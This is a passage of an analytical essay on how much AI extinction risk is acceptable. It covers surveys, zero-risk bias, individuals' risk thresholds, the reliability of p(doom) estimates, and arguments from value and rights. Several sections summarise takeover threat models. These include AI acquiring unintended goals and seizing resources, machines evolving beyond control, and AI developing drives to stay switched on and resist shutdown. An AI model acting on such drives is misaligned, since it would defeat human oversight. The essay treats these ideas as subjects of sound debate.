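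Support for a pause is also a poor measure of how much extinction risk people would accept, because people can want a pause to prevent other harms. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, surveyed 118 machine-learning researchers and 396 registered US voters in October 2023. They asked whether AI progress should speed up, continue at its current rate, slow down or stop in "an indefinite pause". Voters were significantly more in favor of slowing down or pausing than researchers were. Before answering, everyone had rated 18 dangers, including job losses, privacy and discrimination as well as extinction, so a voter who chose the pause may have been thinking mainly of jobs.

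"Indefinite" can also mean either "permanent" or "with no end date set". None of the four options named a level of safety at which a pause would end, so the answers don't show whether respondents would wait until the risk was very low or wait forever. The comparison is also weak on the researchers' side, because only 120 of the 8,000 researchers the team emailed agreed to take part.

In a 2026 poll by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, 64% of respondents said the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, up 12 points from 2024. The surveys by the Future of Life Institute, Rethink Priorities, Noetel and Gruetzemacher all predate the public argument that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, so support for a pause may be higher now.

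### Why people might answer "zero"

If a pollster did ask for the highest acceptable chance of extinction and most people wrote "zero", some of them would surely mean it. But people could also give that answer for at least three other reasons, each of which would make it weaker evidence for zero tolerance.

One explanation for answers of zero is that people round small numbers down. In a survey reported in *Public opinion about existential risk*, 134 of 395 people put the chance of human extinction within 50 years at zero, the most common answer. Most of them probably meant that the chance was too small to bother about, since a literal zero would mean that no asteroid, war or disease could kill everyone in that time. People who use "zero" this way about likelihood may also use it this way about tolerance, in which case they are asking for a near-zero standard.

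The answer options can make this worse. Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected estimates of likelihood with a slider that started at 0% and moved in steps of one percentage point, so a respondent who thought the chance was one in a thousand had to choose between 0% and 1%. The lowest answer in the Harvard survey was "under 5%", labeled "very unlikely or impossible", which combines small risks with no risk. A pollster who used either format to ask about tolerance would count people whose limit was one in a million with people whose limit was zero.

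People also value removing the last part of a risk more than an equal or larger reduction that leaves some risk. Psychologists call this zero-risk bias. *Attitudes Toward Managing Hazardous Waste* (Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther, 1993) reports an experiment in which participants ranked three clean-up plans for two waste sites, one causing eight cases of cancer a year and the other four. Two of the plans prevented six cases each, while the third prevented only five but included all four at the second site. 42% of participants ranked the third plan above at least one of the others.

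The same preference could distort choices about AI. Suppose there is a 1% chance of extinction from AI and a 4% chance from engineered pandemics, with enough money for only one of two programs. The first removes the AI risk and leaves the 4% pandemic risk. The second halves both risks, which leaves a total of about 2.5%. Someone who prefers to reduce a risk to zero might choose the first program, although it leaves humanity in more danger.

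Zero-risk bias can be reasonable. A town whose waste site is completely clean can stop testing the water, and its residents can stop worrying. Eliminating a risk also removes the need to trust an estimate of what remains, which matters a good deal for AI because nobody knows how to estimate its risk. But these benefits must be weighed against what people would give up to reach zero, and survey respondents who answer "zero" have usually not been told what that is.

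A third explanation is that some people regard the question itself as indecent. Psychologists use the term "protected values" for things people say they would not trade for any benefit, such as a child's life or an ancient forest. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) told participants about a hospital administrator who could either pay a million dollars for a boy's liver transplant or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. Participants were angriest when he kept the money for the hospital, but they also thought worse of him for saving the boy after long thought than for saving him at once. When he instead had to choose which of two sick boys would get the only available liver, long thought improved their opinion of him.

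In the first story, hesitation suggested that the administrator had put a price on a child's life. A survey respondent may similarly feel that only a callous person would write "one in ten thousand", because it treats humanity as something to trade away. The respondent would then answer "zero" to express loyalty to other people, perhaps without ever having considered whether to ban an activity with a one-in-a-billion risk.

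Such loyalty can be sincere but less absolute than it sounds. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, found that people who said they would never make a trade often backed down after being asked to think of cases where the benefits might justify it. A tolerance survey could use the same method. If most people who wrote "zero" changed their answer after considering, say, an AI that was very likely to prevent a deadly pandemic, their first answer would have been more a statement of concern than a firm limit. If most kept their answer, that would be evidence that the public supports the moral reading of zero.

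### Does extinction stand apart?

Many arguments for zero tolerance depend on extinction being far worse than any other disaster, because nobody would be left to recover from it. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested whether ordinary people agree. They surveyed 2,507 people, drawn from the British and US public and from British students, and adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. It compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone.

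Most people ranked the outcomes in the expected order. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. Someone who thinks extinction is uniquely terrible, because it also prevents all future generations from existing, should choose the second. In the basic version of the question, fewer than a quarter did. In a world of eight billion people, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion, so the majority's answer makes sense if they were mainly counting deaths.

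More people judged extinction uniquely bad when researchers reminded them of the long-term consequences, and about three-quarters did when told that survival would lead to an extremely good future. Answers given without these prompts may therefore reflect what people had in mind at the time more than a settled view that future generations don't matter.

Participants in these experiments judged how bad extinction is, but were not asked how much risk they would accept. Still, the results make it doubtful that people who answered "zero" unprompted would do so because extinction is uniquely final. Many participants would probably also answer "zero" for a disaster that killed 80% of humanity or the population of a single city. If so, their answer would apply equally to nuclear weapons and dangerous laboratory research, which governments permit despite a risk above zero, and would give no particular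 reason to hold AI to a stricter standard.

### What an answer of zero could support

People's answers would matter to some extent even if their reasoning were muddled, just as a surgeon has to respect a patient's refusal of an operation whether or not the patient understands the statistics. If most people said they would accept no chance of extinction from AI, companies could hardly claim that the public had agreed to the risk. That would strengthen the complaint that the companies are gambling with other people's lives.

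A survey finding that many people want zero risk would be weak guidance for a regulator. Wanting zero risk doesn't make it achievable, or show that a world without advanced AI would be safer. Survey answers don't show how much people would give up to get zero risk. People may also have little will to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking directly about existential risk is unlikely to build the kind of civil society movement that would demand action.

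A better survey could settle some of this. It would ask people to choose the highest chance of extinction they would accept from AI: one in a hundred, one in ten thousand, one in a million or "none, however small". It would state the period, the benefits and the risk of extinction without AI. It would also ask the same people the same question about nuclear power and research on dangerous viruses. Respondents who chose "none" every time would either be consistently rejecting any risk of extinction or be reacting to the word "extinction". Those who chose it only for AI would have to explain what makes AI different, and their reasons could be better evidence than the level of risk they chose.

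Until someone runs such a survey, campaigners can fairly say that many people reject a risk of 1% or more, even in return for enormous benefits, and that large majorities want proof of safety first. Most published estimates of the danger from AI are above 1%, so these polls support the claim that the present risk is far too high. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-million risk would answer nearly all of these questions the same way as someone who would accept no risk.

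## Halting because the risk is high or because it is not zero

A person who would reject a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction can join the same protest as one who would accept any chance below 5%, because both may want AI development to stop now. Both follow the rule "halt if p is greater than t", where p is the probability that AI causes extinction if development goes ahead, and t is the highest acceptable probability. Under this rule, people can justify a halt by arguing that p is large or by setting t at zero, so that any real chance is enough.

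We can find out which argument a person relies on by asking whether they would still call for a halt if everyone knew that p was 1%, one in 10,000, or one in a billion. Someone who would let development resume at one of these levels accepts some risk and is arguing about its size, while someone who would still halt at one in a billion has zero tolerance, or so close to zero that the difference hardly matters in practice.

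The question has to stipulate that the number is correct. Otherwise a speaker may insist on a halt because she doubts that anyone could establish so low a risk, not because she refuses all risk. It also matters that p is the risk without a halt. One reader commented on Hanania's article that some optimistic forecasters surely expect governments to restrict AI, so their low numbers are no argument against restricting it. Similarly, a doctor may expect a patient to live because she expects him to have an operation, and her optimism is no reason to cancel it.

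### Where people draw the line

In an online discussion before OpenAI released GPT-5, Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has written about AI forecasting, said he would be OK with a pause if the chance of doom from AI was greater than one in three. He called this an off-the-cuff answer and added that the absolute level of risk might matter less than how pausing compares with carrying on.

Joseph Miller of PauseAI would accept about a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction for each new GPT model, given the benefits of AI. He guessed that GPT-5 carried about that much risk, so he would have let OpenAI release it and then called for a pause. He would accept more risk if someone had a concrete plan for using AI to prevent pandemics and other man-made disasters, but he thought AI would probably increase those risks before it reduced them. Although Miller's limit is more than 3,000 times stricter than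 Barnett's, another participant still found it reckless, calling it "wild" because it amounts to 800,000 deaths on average in a population of eight billion.

In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, commented on the Statement on Superintelligence. He wanted nobody to build superintelligence until the risk of everyone dying was very low: "Not zero, but far lower than it is now or will be soon." He doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. He thinks people should reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most things, because never building it would also have large downsides.

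Even Remmelt Ellen, the Stop AI organizer who explained the group's 2024 sit-in, allowed for some risk. Ellen argued against developing AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any work people can) without a guarantee that the long-term risk is below "some reasonably tiny % threshold". This position is less absolute than the press release Stop AI issued the following year.

The table applies the test to these statements. The entries for Mowshowitz and Ellen are partly guesses, since neither gave a number.

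| Who | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = one in 10,000 | p = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett | Go ahead | Go ahead | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Miller (per model) | Halt | Halt | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Mowshowitz | Halt | Probably halt | Unclear | Probably go ahead |
| Ellen (2024) | Halt | Probably halt | Unclear | Go ahead, if someone can guarantee the figure |
| Stop AI (2025) | Halt | Halt | Halt | Halt |

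Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known advocate of a ban, doesn't fit the table because his limit depends on the alternative. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that he would accept a powerful AI that carried out one decisive task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thought the likely alternative was everyone's death. His position is about as far from zero tolerance as Barnett's, and he wants a ban because he thinks p is very high.

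### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die

In their 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that p is very high. Their argument starts from how companies make modern AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well in training, rather than writing its behavior line by line, and nobody fully understands the result.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system made this way to acquire goals its makers did not intend. They compare training to natural selection, which gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. Humans then invented sweeteners that supply almost none. A superintelligence with strange goals would find uses for the land, energy and materials that people need to live, and would be able to take them.

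In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, Singal notes that people who fear AI often use a "paperclip maximizer" to illustrate how it could wipe out humanity without hating anyone. This imaginary machine pursues the harmless-sounding goal of making paperclips until nothing else is left. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers usually learn from failures, but that nobody would survive to learn from a failure that caused extinction.

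Yudkowsky puts the chance of extinction above 99%. He and Soares argue that humanity will go extinct if someone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. If researchers found a method that reliably gave AI the intended goals, the argument for a ban would lose its main premise.

If the chance that AI causes human extinction is 99%, all the ways humanity could survive have a combined chance of only 1%. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) sorts these ways into four groups. Scientific obstacles could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or governments could ban the research. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that tried.

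Because Yudkowsky and Soares assume that someone builds superintelligence, they only have to rule out benign goals and successful detection. If each of these had a 10% chance of saving humanity when the other failed, the probability of extinction would be 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. For extinction to be 99% likely, each could have only about a 0.5% chance. Someone who claims 99% without assuming that superintelligence gets built must also rule out scientific obstacles and a ban.

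The book has persuaded some readers of much less than its title claims. The founder of the AI lab Lossfunk thought it excellent but came away believing only that the probability of doom was "definitely non-zero", according to *Human behavior is an intuition-pump for AI risk*. That belief would be enough for a halt if t were zero, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a far stronger claim.

In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, Gyges rejects the claim that extinction is nearly certain. Gyges considers AI roughly as dangerous as physics or biology, perhaps more so, and would manage its risks similarly, so Gyges concludes that a complete ban is not the only rational response. But disproving near certainty defeats only the argument that starts from it. Someone could agree that the probability of extinction is far below 99% and still think that 5% justifies a ban.

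### Stop AI's claim of 99%

Stop AI reached a similar estimate by a much worse argument. In its press release for the sit-in, the group put the chance of extinction above 99% "because there is no way to prove" that an AGI won't eventually want something that leads to human extinction.

Without proof that AGI is safe, the probability of extinction could be close to one or close to zero, so the lack of proof does not show that it is above 99%. Nobody can prove before the draw that a lottery ticket will lose, but it almost certainly will. By the same reasoning, survival would also have to be more than 99% likely, because nobody can prove that AGI will kill everyone, and the two probabilities cannot both be right.

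Ellen admitted that the press release contained a leap, and then gave a separate argument that does not depend on an AI's goals. Computer hardware and the factories that make it need conditions that would kill people, such as extreme temperatures and harsh chemicals. If AI replaced all human workers, it would also come to manage conditions across the environment. Its parts and programs would vary a little from copy to copy, and the variants best at getting themselves maintained and copied would spread, much as in biological evolution. Over time the machines would reshape the world to meet their needs. Ellen thinks no control system could catch and correct all of these effects, so lethal ones would eventually build up.

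Unlike the appeal to missing proof, this argument gives a reason to expect extinction, but it is hard to establish. Computers can copy programs exactly and check the copies for errors, so selection has much less variation to act on than it does in living things. People might also keep choosing which machines to build, as breeders choose which dogs to breed. Ellen's argument requires every such control to fail eventually, and Ellen concedes that the rate of failure is unknown. "Eventually" could mean 20 years or 50,000 years, and those call for very different policies today.

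### Why experts disagree about p

Part of the disagreement comes from different views of what AI is. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a large machine-learning conference, and 111 experts took part. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving system, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The other group saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives to preserve itself and gain control.

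Field also asked when people should build AGI. Experts who answered "never" mostly rejected the claim that people can always turn AI off, with an average agreement of 1.8 on a five-point scale. Those who wanted AGI soon leaned toward accepting it, with an average of 3.4. This suggests that the experts who oppose AGI do so largely because they think p is high. If they opposed it only because the risk is not zero, they would have no particular reason to differ from their colleagues about off switches. Some may both think p is high and refuse any risk.

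Many of the experts knew little about the arguments for a high p. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that intelligent systems will pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their main goals are. Among experts who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than humans, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

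Field suggests that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship program that also funded the study. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was a modest −0.23, so knowledge of the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

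Teaching experts the arguments may not reduce their disagreement either. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings, including one that did not mention extinction, and found no significant effect on their views. The experts' views changed less than those of the audience at Soares's Harvard talk, although a few pages of reading are a weaker test than an hour with a persuasive speaker.

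### Whether the estimates can justify a halt

A government that halted AI development because the probability of extinction is high would have to explain how it knew. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it couldn't. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they describe three ways a forecaster can defend a probability and argue that none works for AI extinction risk.

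Forecasters have no similar past events from which to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and no theory from which to calculate it. Scientists can estimate how often a huge asteroid should hit because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the relation between size and frequency. For AI, forecasters have to rely on personal judgment, and their estimates differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, while skilled general forecasters gave 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, with money at stake, and few changed their minds.

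Narayanan and Kapoor show why we can't use forecasters' records to decide whose estimates of very small risks to trust. If one forecaster always states the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, the second overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Few of the events they forecast are that unlikely, and the overstatement barely affects the score. An examiner would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record and still exaggerate the risk of extinction thousands of times over.

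Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and because a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment within the AI safety community. They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

They republished the essay in September 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new introduction, they judged the latest estimates no more rigorous than those of 2024. They complained that policymakers may mistake these numbers for the output of a tested method, but they did not accuse forecasters of meaning to mislead, and Narayanan advises a panel of experts who forecast AI progress. Michael Vermeer of the think tank RAND takes a similar view and calls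 predictions of extinction "prophecies", according to the L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). Ellen, who believes extinction is nearly certain, also thinks that collecting people's p(doom) guesses is a poor way to find out the truth.

If nobody can estimate p, though, nobody can certify that it is low, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the original essay. In that essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but they can hardly be confident about a policy's effect on a risk they believe nobody can estimate. Past data can't show that p is low either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but this would describe today's systems and not the future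 ones that people fear.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That may be a good rule for politics, but it doesn't make the risk any smaller, and governments already reverse the burden for new medicines by requiring makers to show that a drug is safe before selling it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects a related step in Narayanan and Kapoor's later work, where they class some risks as "speculative" and then give them lower priority.

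How much the unreliability matters also depends on t. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. Barnett would go ahead on any of these estimates, since they all fall below his threshold of one in three. Someone who applied Miller's limit of one in 10,000 to the whole century would halt on any of them, since even 0.25% is far above that limit. The experts' disagreement affects the decision only for someone whose threshold lies inside the range, such as 1%.

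Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that all the experts may be wrong in the same direction. But for the true risk to be below one in 10,000, even the lowest estimate in that range would have to be at least 25 times too high. Narayanan and Kapoor consider errors that large possible, and nobody can show that they are mistaken.

Policymakers can also act usefully without settling on a number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends that risk analysts supplement experts' probability estimates with other tools for handling uncertainty. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* favors examining the specific ways a catastrophe could happen over estimating its probability.

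Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, which may include research on AI safety. The mathematician Tim Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety research institute because he did not know how worried to be. Gowers (2026) estimates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average. This is a good argument for a fairly cheap research program but a much weaker one for a halt, which would cost far more.

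### What a refusal of all trade-offs must defend

People who accept no risk of extinction can avoid most of this dispute over how high the risk is. RAND researchers, including Vermeer, studied how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. According to the L.A. Times, they found that anyone who attempted it would face significant constraints, but that such threats "cannot be ruled out". That finding does little to support the claim that the risk is high, but it could be enough to justify a halt for someone with zero tolerance.

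Under a zero-tolerance standard, only a forecast of zero removes the case for halting, and some people do forecast zero. Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator (not the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan), put the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero" in a debate that Shapira published as *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. He argues that no one system will take over because AI will develop in a market with many competitors, where somebody has to pay for every data center. But he also sees a 5% chance that by 2050 people will have discarded every human body in favor of silicon. Many people would call that extinction, so his forecast of zero depends partly on what he counts as doom.

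A person with zero tolerance needs very little evidence to justify a halt, but cannot accept any risk of extinction, whatever the benefit. They would have to turn down an AI that was certain to cure cancer if it had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone. Someone who argues that the probability of extinction is high could welcome that AI, so they do not have to defend rejecting it.

Defenders of zero tolerance also have to say which risks count as real. Governments spend almost nothing on preventing an alien invasion, although nobody can prove that the chance of one is zero. If every conceivable danger counted, the rule would forbid almost any new technology, and perhaps a halt to AI as well, since someone could imagine a disaster that only advanced AI could prevent. If a risk counts only when there is good evidence for it, defenders of the rule still have to argue about evidence,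 though they need much less of it than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

Campaigners can be tempted to use whichever argument is being challenged less. When critics call a 99% estimate unfounded, a speaker may answer that even a tiny chance of extinction is too much. The same speaker may say the chance is not tiny when critics object that people accept tiny chances of disaster all the time. Both replies may be sincere, but they lead to different demands.

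## Zero as a moral principle

Someone who would still halt AI development at a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction needs a reason that doesn't depend on the odds. On the moral reading of "zero", nobody may knowingly impose any chance of extinction on everyone. The two main arguments for this principle are based on how bad extinction is and on what people may do to each other without permission.

### The argument from value

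The argument from value has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Extinction is worse than any finite benefit is good, so no benefit could make up for the certain loss of humanity.
2. If no benefit could make up for a certain loss, no benefit could make up for any chance of that loss.
3. Advanced AI carries some chance of extinction, and its benefits, however large, are finite.
4. Therefore no benefit of advanced AI could justify building it.

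Most people would probably accept that nothing could make up for certain extinction, since even a cure for cancer is worthless if nobody is left to take it. It is much harder to defend the claim that nothing could make up for a mere chance of extinction, because people reject the same reasoning in their own lives. Few would agree to die tonight for any sum of money, but the same people will drive across town to save ten dollars, even though the drive slightly raises their chance of dying.

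Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, includes this everyday attitude as the continuity axiom. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, ranked from best to worst: AI cures most diseases and causes no deaths, the world carries on as it is, or everyone dies. Under the axiom, a gamble between the best and worst outcomes is better than the certainty of the middle one if the chance of the worst is small enough.

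The acceptable probability of extinction depends on how bad extinction is compared with how good the cures are. If the present world has a value of 0, the world with the cures a value of 1, and extinction a value of −L, then a gamble with a probability p of extinction is worth (1 − p) − pL. This is above zero whenever p is below 1/(1 + L). If extinction is a billion times as bad as the cures are good, the limit is about one in a billion. The limit shrinks as L grows but stays above zero for any finite L.

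A person who holds that the acceptable probability is exactly zero has to reject the continuity axiom and claim that avoiding extinction outranks any amount of any other good. Philosophers call this lexical priority, after the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) gives several examples, including Cardinal Newman's belief that a single minor sin is worse than any amount of worldly suffering. Someone who gave avoiding extinction lexical priority would compare options by their probability of extinction, and would consider the benefits only if those probabilities were equal.

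This ranking still leaves open how to treat uncertain losses. If the priority applied only when extinction was certain, it would almost never apply, since even Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the probability below 100%. If it applied only above some threshold, it would permit small risks. The argument from value justifies a limit of zero only if the priority applies to every probability above zero.

### What lexical priority would require

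Suppose a government can spend its budget in one of two ways. One would end malaria and leave the risk of extinction this century at 2.0000000001%. The other would help nobody but leave the risk at exactly 2%. If avoiding extinction has lexical priority, the government must let malaria continue. Other benefits would count only when the options carried exactly the same risk. That would hardly ever happen, because almost any large decision about trade, schools or research changes the risk of extinction a little, if only through a long chain of unlikely events.

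Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe the same problem for infinitely good outcomes in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are nearly certain that nobody can achieve an infinite payoff. These descendants could build a utopia, but if they care above all about the chance of an infinite payoff, they will spend nearly everything on research that will almost certainly fail. They will continue until they are completely certain it will fail, which may never happen. A civilization that gave lexical priority to survival could similarly live in poverty forever to cut its risk of extinction from one in a trillion to one in two trillion.

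Beckstead and Thomas concede that such an obsession might change few decisions in practice, because whatever helps our descendants survive and flourish tends to be good by ordinary standards too. The same is probably true of avoiding extinction, since peace and good public health should lower the risk and are also good by ordinary standards. But the reasons would be bizarre, because the main reason to prevent a war would be its tiny effect on the chance of extinction, and the deaths of soldiers and civilians would hardly matter. In many other cases nobody could apply the rule, because nobody could tell which option was safer by a trillionth of a percentage point.

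Lexical priority also does not reliably rule out AI. An AI that might kill everyone could still lower the total risk of extinction by preventing other disasters, and anyone who gave lexical priority to avoiding extinction would then have to build it. A campaigner who still wanted to forbid it would need a reason to treat killing everyone as worse than failing to prevent everyone's death, and the argument from value contains no such reason.

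### Bostrom's rule of thumb

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made perhaps the best-known case for putting existential risk first. According to Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, he argued that utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare and are neutral about risk should make minimizing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". He later proposed a principle called maxipok, under which people acting for the impartial good should maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Taken strictly, maxipok gives this goal absolute priority over all others, but Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb.

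His utilitarian argument doesn't support zero tolerance either. If the future could contain a million billion lives, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save a billion lives on average, more than almost any other project could achieve. But the same reasoning can justify taking the risk. If AI would double the value of the future but cause extinction with probability p, the expected value of the future would be 2(1 − p) times its value without AI, so a utilitarian should accept any risk below 50%. If AI would improve the future by only 1%, she should still accept a risk of almost 1%.

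Forethought's *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) gives an example in which eliminating extinction risk would do more harm than good. The world's governments could unite and reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but the world government would lock in authoritarian rule and make the future 5% less valuable. If a good future is worth 100, staying as we are is worth 99 on average and the world government is worth 95. Someone who gave avoiding extinction lexical priority would have to choose the world government, even if it made the future half as valuable.

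### Why some refusals of tiny risks make sense

People who reject zero tolerance also face a problem. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and only slightly lowers the chance of getting it. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for an unimaginably long life that has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, and dies that night.

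Each trade looks excellent, but accepting them all is absurd. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such choices has one of three unattractive features. Some theories permit refusing a slight drop in the chance of success even for an arbitrarily larger prize. Others recommend giving up any sure thing for a tiny chance of a large enough prize. The rest allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

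So the fact that people with zero tolerance refuse a tiny extra risk in return for an enormous benefit can't be a decisive objection to their view. Anyone who wants to avoid the devil's last ticket and keep their preferences in a consistent order must refuse a trade like that at some point. But they could accept the first thousand trades and then stop, while someone with zero tolerance would have to refuse the first, even if it added only a one-in-a-trillion risk.

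*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) defends lexical priority more directly, arguing that theories with such priorities can give satisfactory guidance about risk. One possible repair is to ignore every chance below some very small threshold, so that survival takes priority only when the risk is above it. This would let the government in the malaria example save lives, if the threshold applied to the difference in risk between its options.

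A one-in-a-million chance of extinction can be divided into a thousand different ways of dying out, each with a one-in-a-billion chance, and a careless decision-maker who disregards chances below some level might ignore them all. She can avoid this by adding up every route to extinction before comparing the total with the level. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that, near the level, a difference of a trillionth of a percent would matter more than any benefit, which is hard to believe wherever she sets the level. She would also have replaced the zero standard with a near-zero one.

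### The argument from rights

The argument from rights also has three premises:

1. Everyone has a right not to be killed by other people.
2. A right not to suffer a harm includes a right that others not impose any chance of that harm without consent.
3. Whoever builds superintelligence imposes some chance of death on everyone, including many people who have not consented, and nobody can opt out.
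4. Therefore nobody may build it.

This argument is a much better fit for the campaigners' complaint about gambling with other people's lives. It does not require extinction to be infinitely bad. It also still applies to an AI that lowers the total risk, because a right not to be killed limits what people may do even for a good purpose. For example, a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others.

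The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks that many public disputes about technology come down to this difference. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) explains that supporters of nuclear power stress how small the risks are, while opponents object to risking a huge accident at all. Telling the opponents that the probability is lower than they thought doesn't fully answer them, because their complaint is about what the operators are doing to other people.

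A right not to be killed protects a person equally whether she would die alone or with everyone else. If that right forbids a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, it also forbids a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a single stranger.

### The paralysis problem

A woman who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that each of its residents will die. Few of them have agreed to this, and someone who needs to cross the street cannot easily opt out. If people have a right against any risk of being killed, her drive violates the rights of every resident. Heating a house with coal or running a factory would violate people's rights in the same way. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem, because a right against all risk would make almost every ordinary activity wrong.

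Robert Nozick, a philosopher known for his strong view of individual rights, asked how likely a rights violation must be before imposing the risk is itself a violation. He saw that permitting any risk below a set limit fits badly with a theory on which stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If no harm is too small to count, it is hard to see why a probability would be. Hansson agrees that believers in such rights would have to take the limit from outside their theory.

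Another way to avoid paralysis is to forbid only intended harm. Such a rule permits driving, because drivers don't intend to hit anyone, but forbids a pilot from bombing civilians to frighten their government into surrender. However, AI companies don't intend to kill anyone either, so the rule would also permit them to build superintelligence at almost any level of risk.

Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, argues that people who impose risks have rights too, and that a theory must take both sides into account. This could explain why a driver may impose a small risk on others when an AI company may not. People need to travel, heat their homes and earn a living, and they couldn't live normal lives if all the risks involved were banned. Nobody needs to build superintelligence in that way. A patient whom only a superintelligence could cure has a stronger claim than the company, but most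 people who believe in rights think the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to rescue. Weighing rights still doesn't require zero risk, because a weighty enough claim could justify a small enough risk.

### Two acts at 0.9%

A limit on probability also causes problems when people act more than once. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith discuss a skier who is about to cause several deaths. A bystander can save the victims only by shooting him, but does not know whether he is endangering them on purpose. Suppose it is always wrong to kill a skier who means no harm, and the bystander may shoot only if the chance that the skier means no harm is below 1%.

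Suppose there are two such skiers on separate slopes, each with a 0.9% chance of meaning no harm. The bystander may shoot each one, whether or not he shoots the other. But the chance that at least one of them means no harm is 1 − 0.991<sup>2</sup>, or about 1.8%. If the limit also applies to the two shootings together, he may shoot each skier but not both.

The same thing can happen with AI if two companies each release a model with an independent 0.9% chance of causing extinction. Each release is below the limit, but together they carry a risk of about 1.8%. If both models would instead fail for exactly the same reason, the combined risk could be as low as 0.9%. Huemer argues that if each of two acts is right whether or not the other happens, doing both should also be right. He includes "whether or not the other happens" to exclude cases where the acts interfere with each other, such as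 when a bomb disposal expert can safely cut either of two wires but not both.

One reply is to treat the 1% as a budget shared by everyone. Once the first company has used 0.9%, the second may add only about 0.1%. Huemer objects that courts could not work this way. Every conviction carries some chance of punishing an innocent person, so each would use up part of the budget, and later juries would have to demand near certainty. The objection is weaker for AI, because few companies can build the most advanced systems and a regulator could keep track of them. But a shared budget is odd as a moral principle, because it could make releasing the second company's model wrong only because a rival released one first, even if both models were equally safe.

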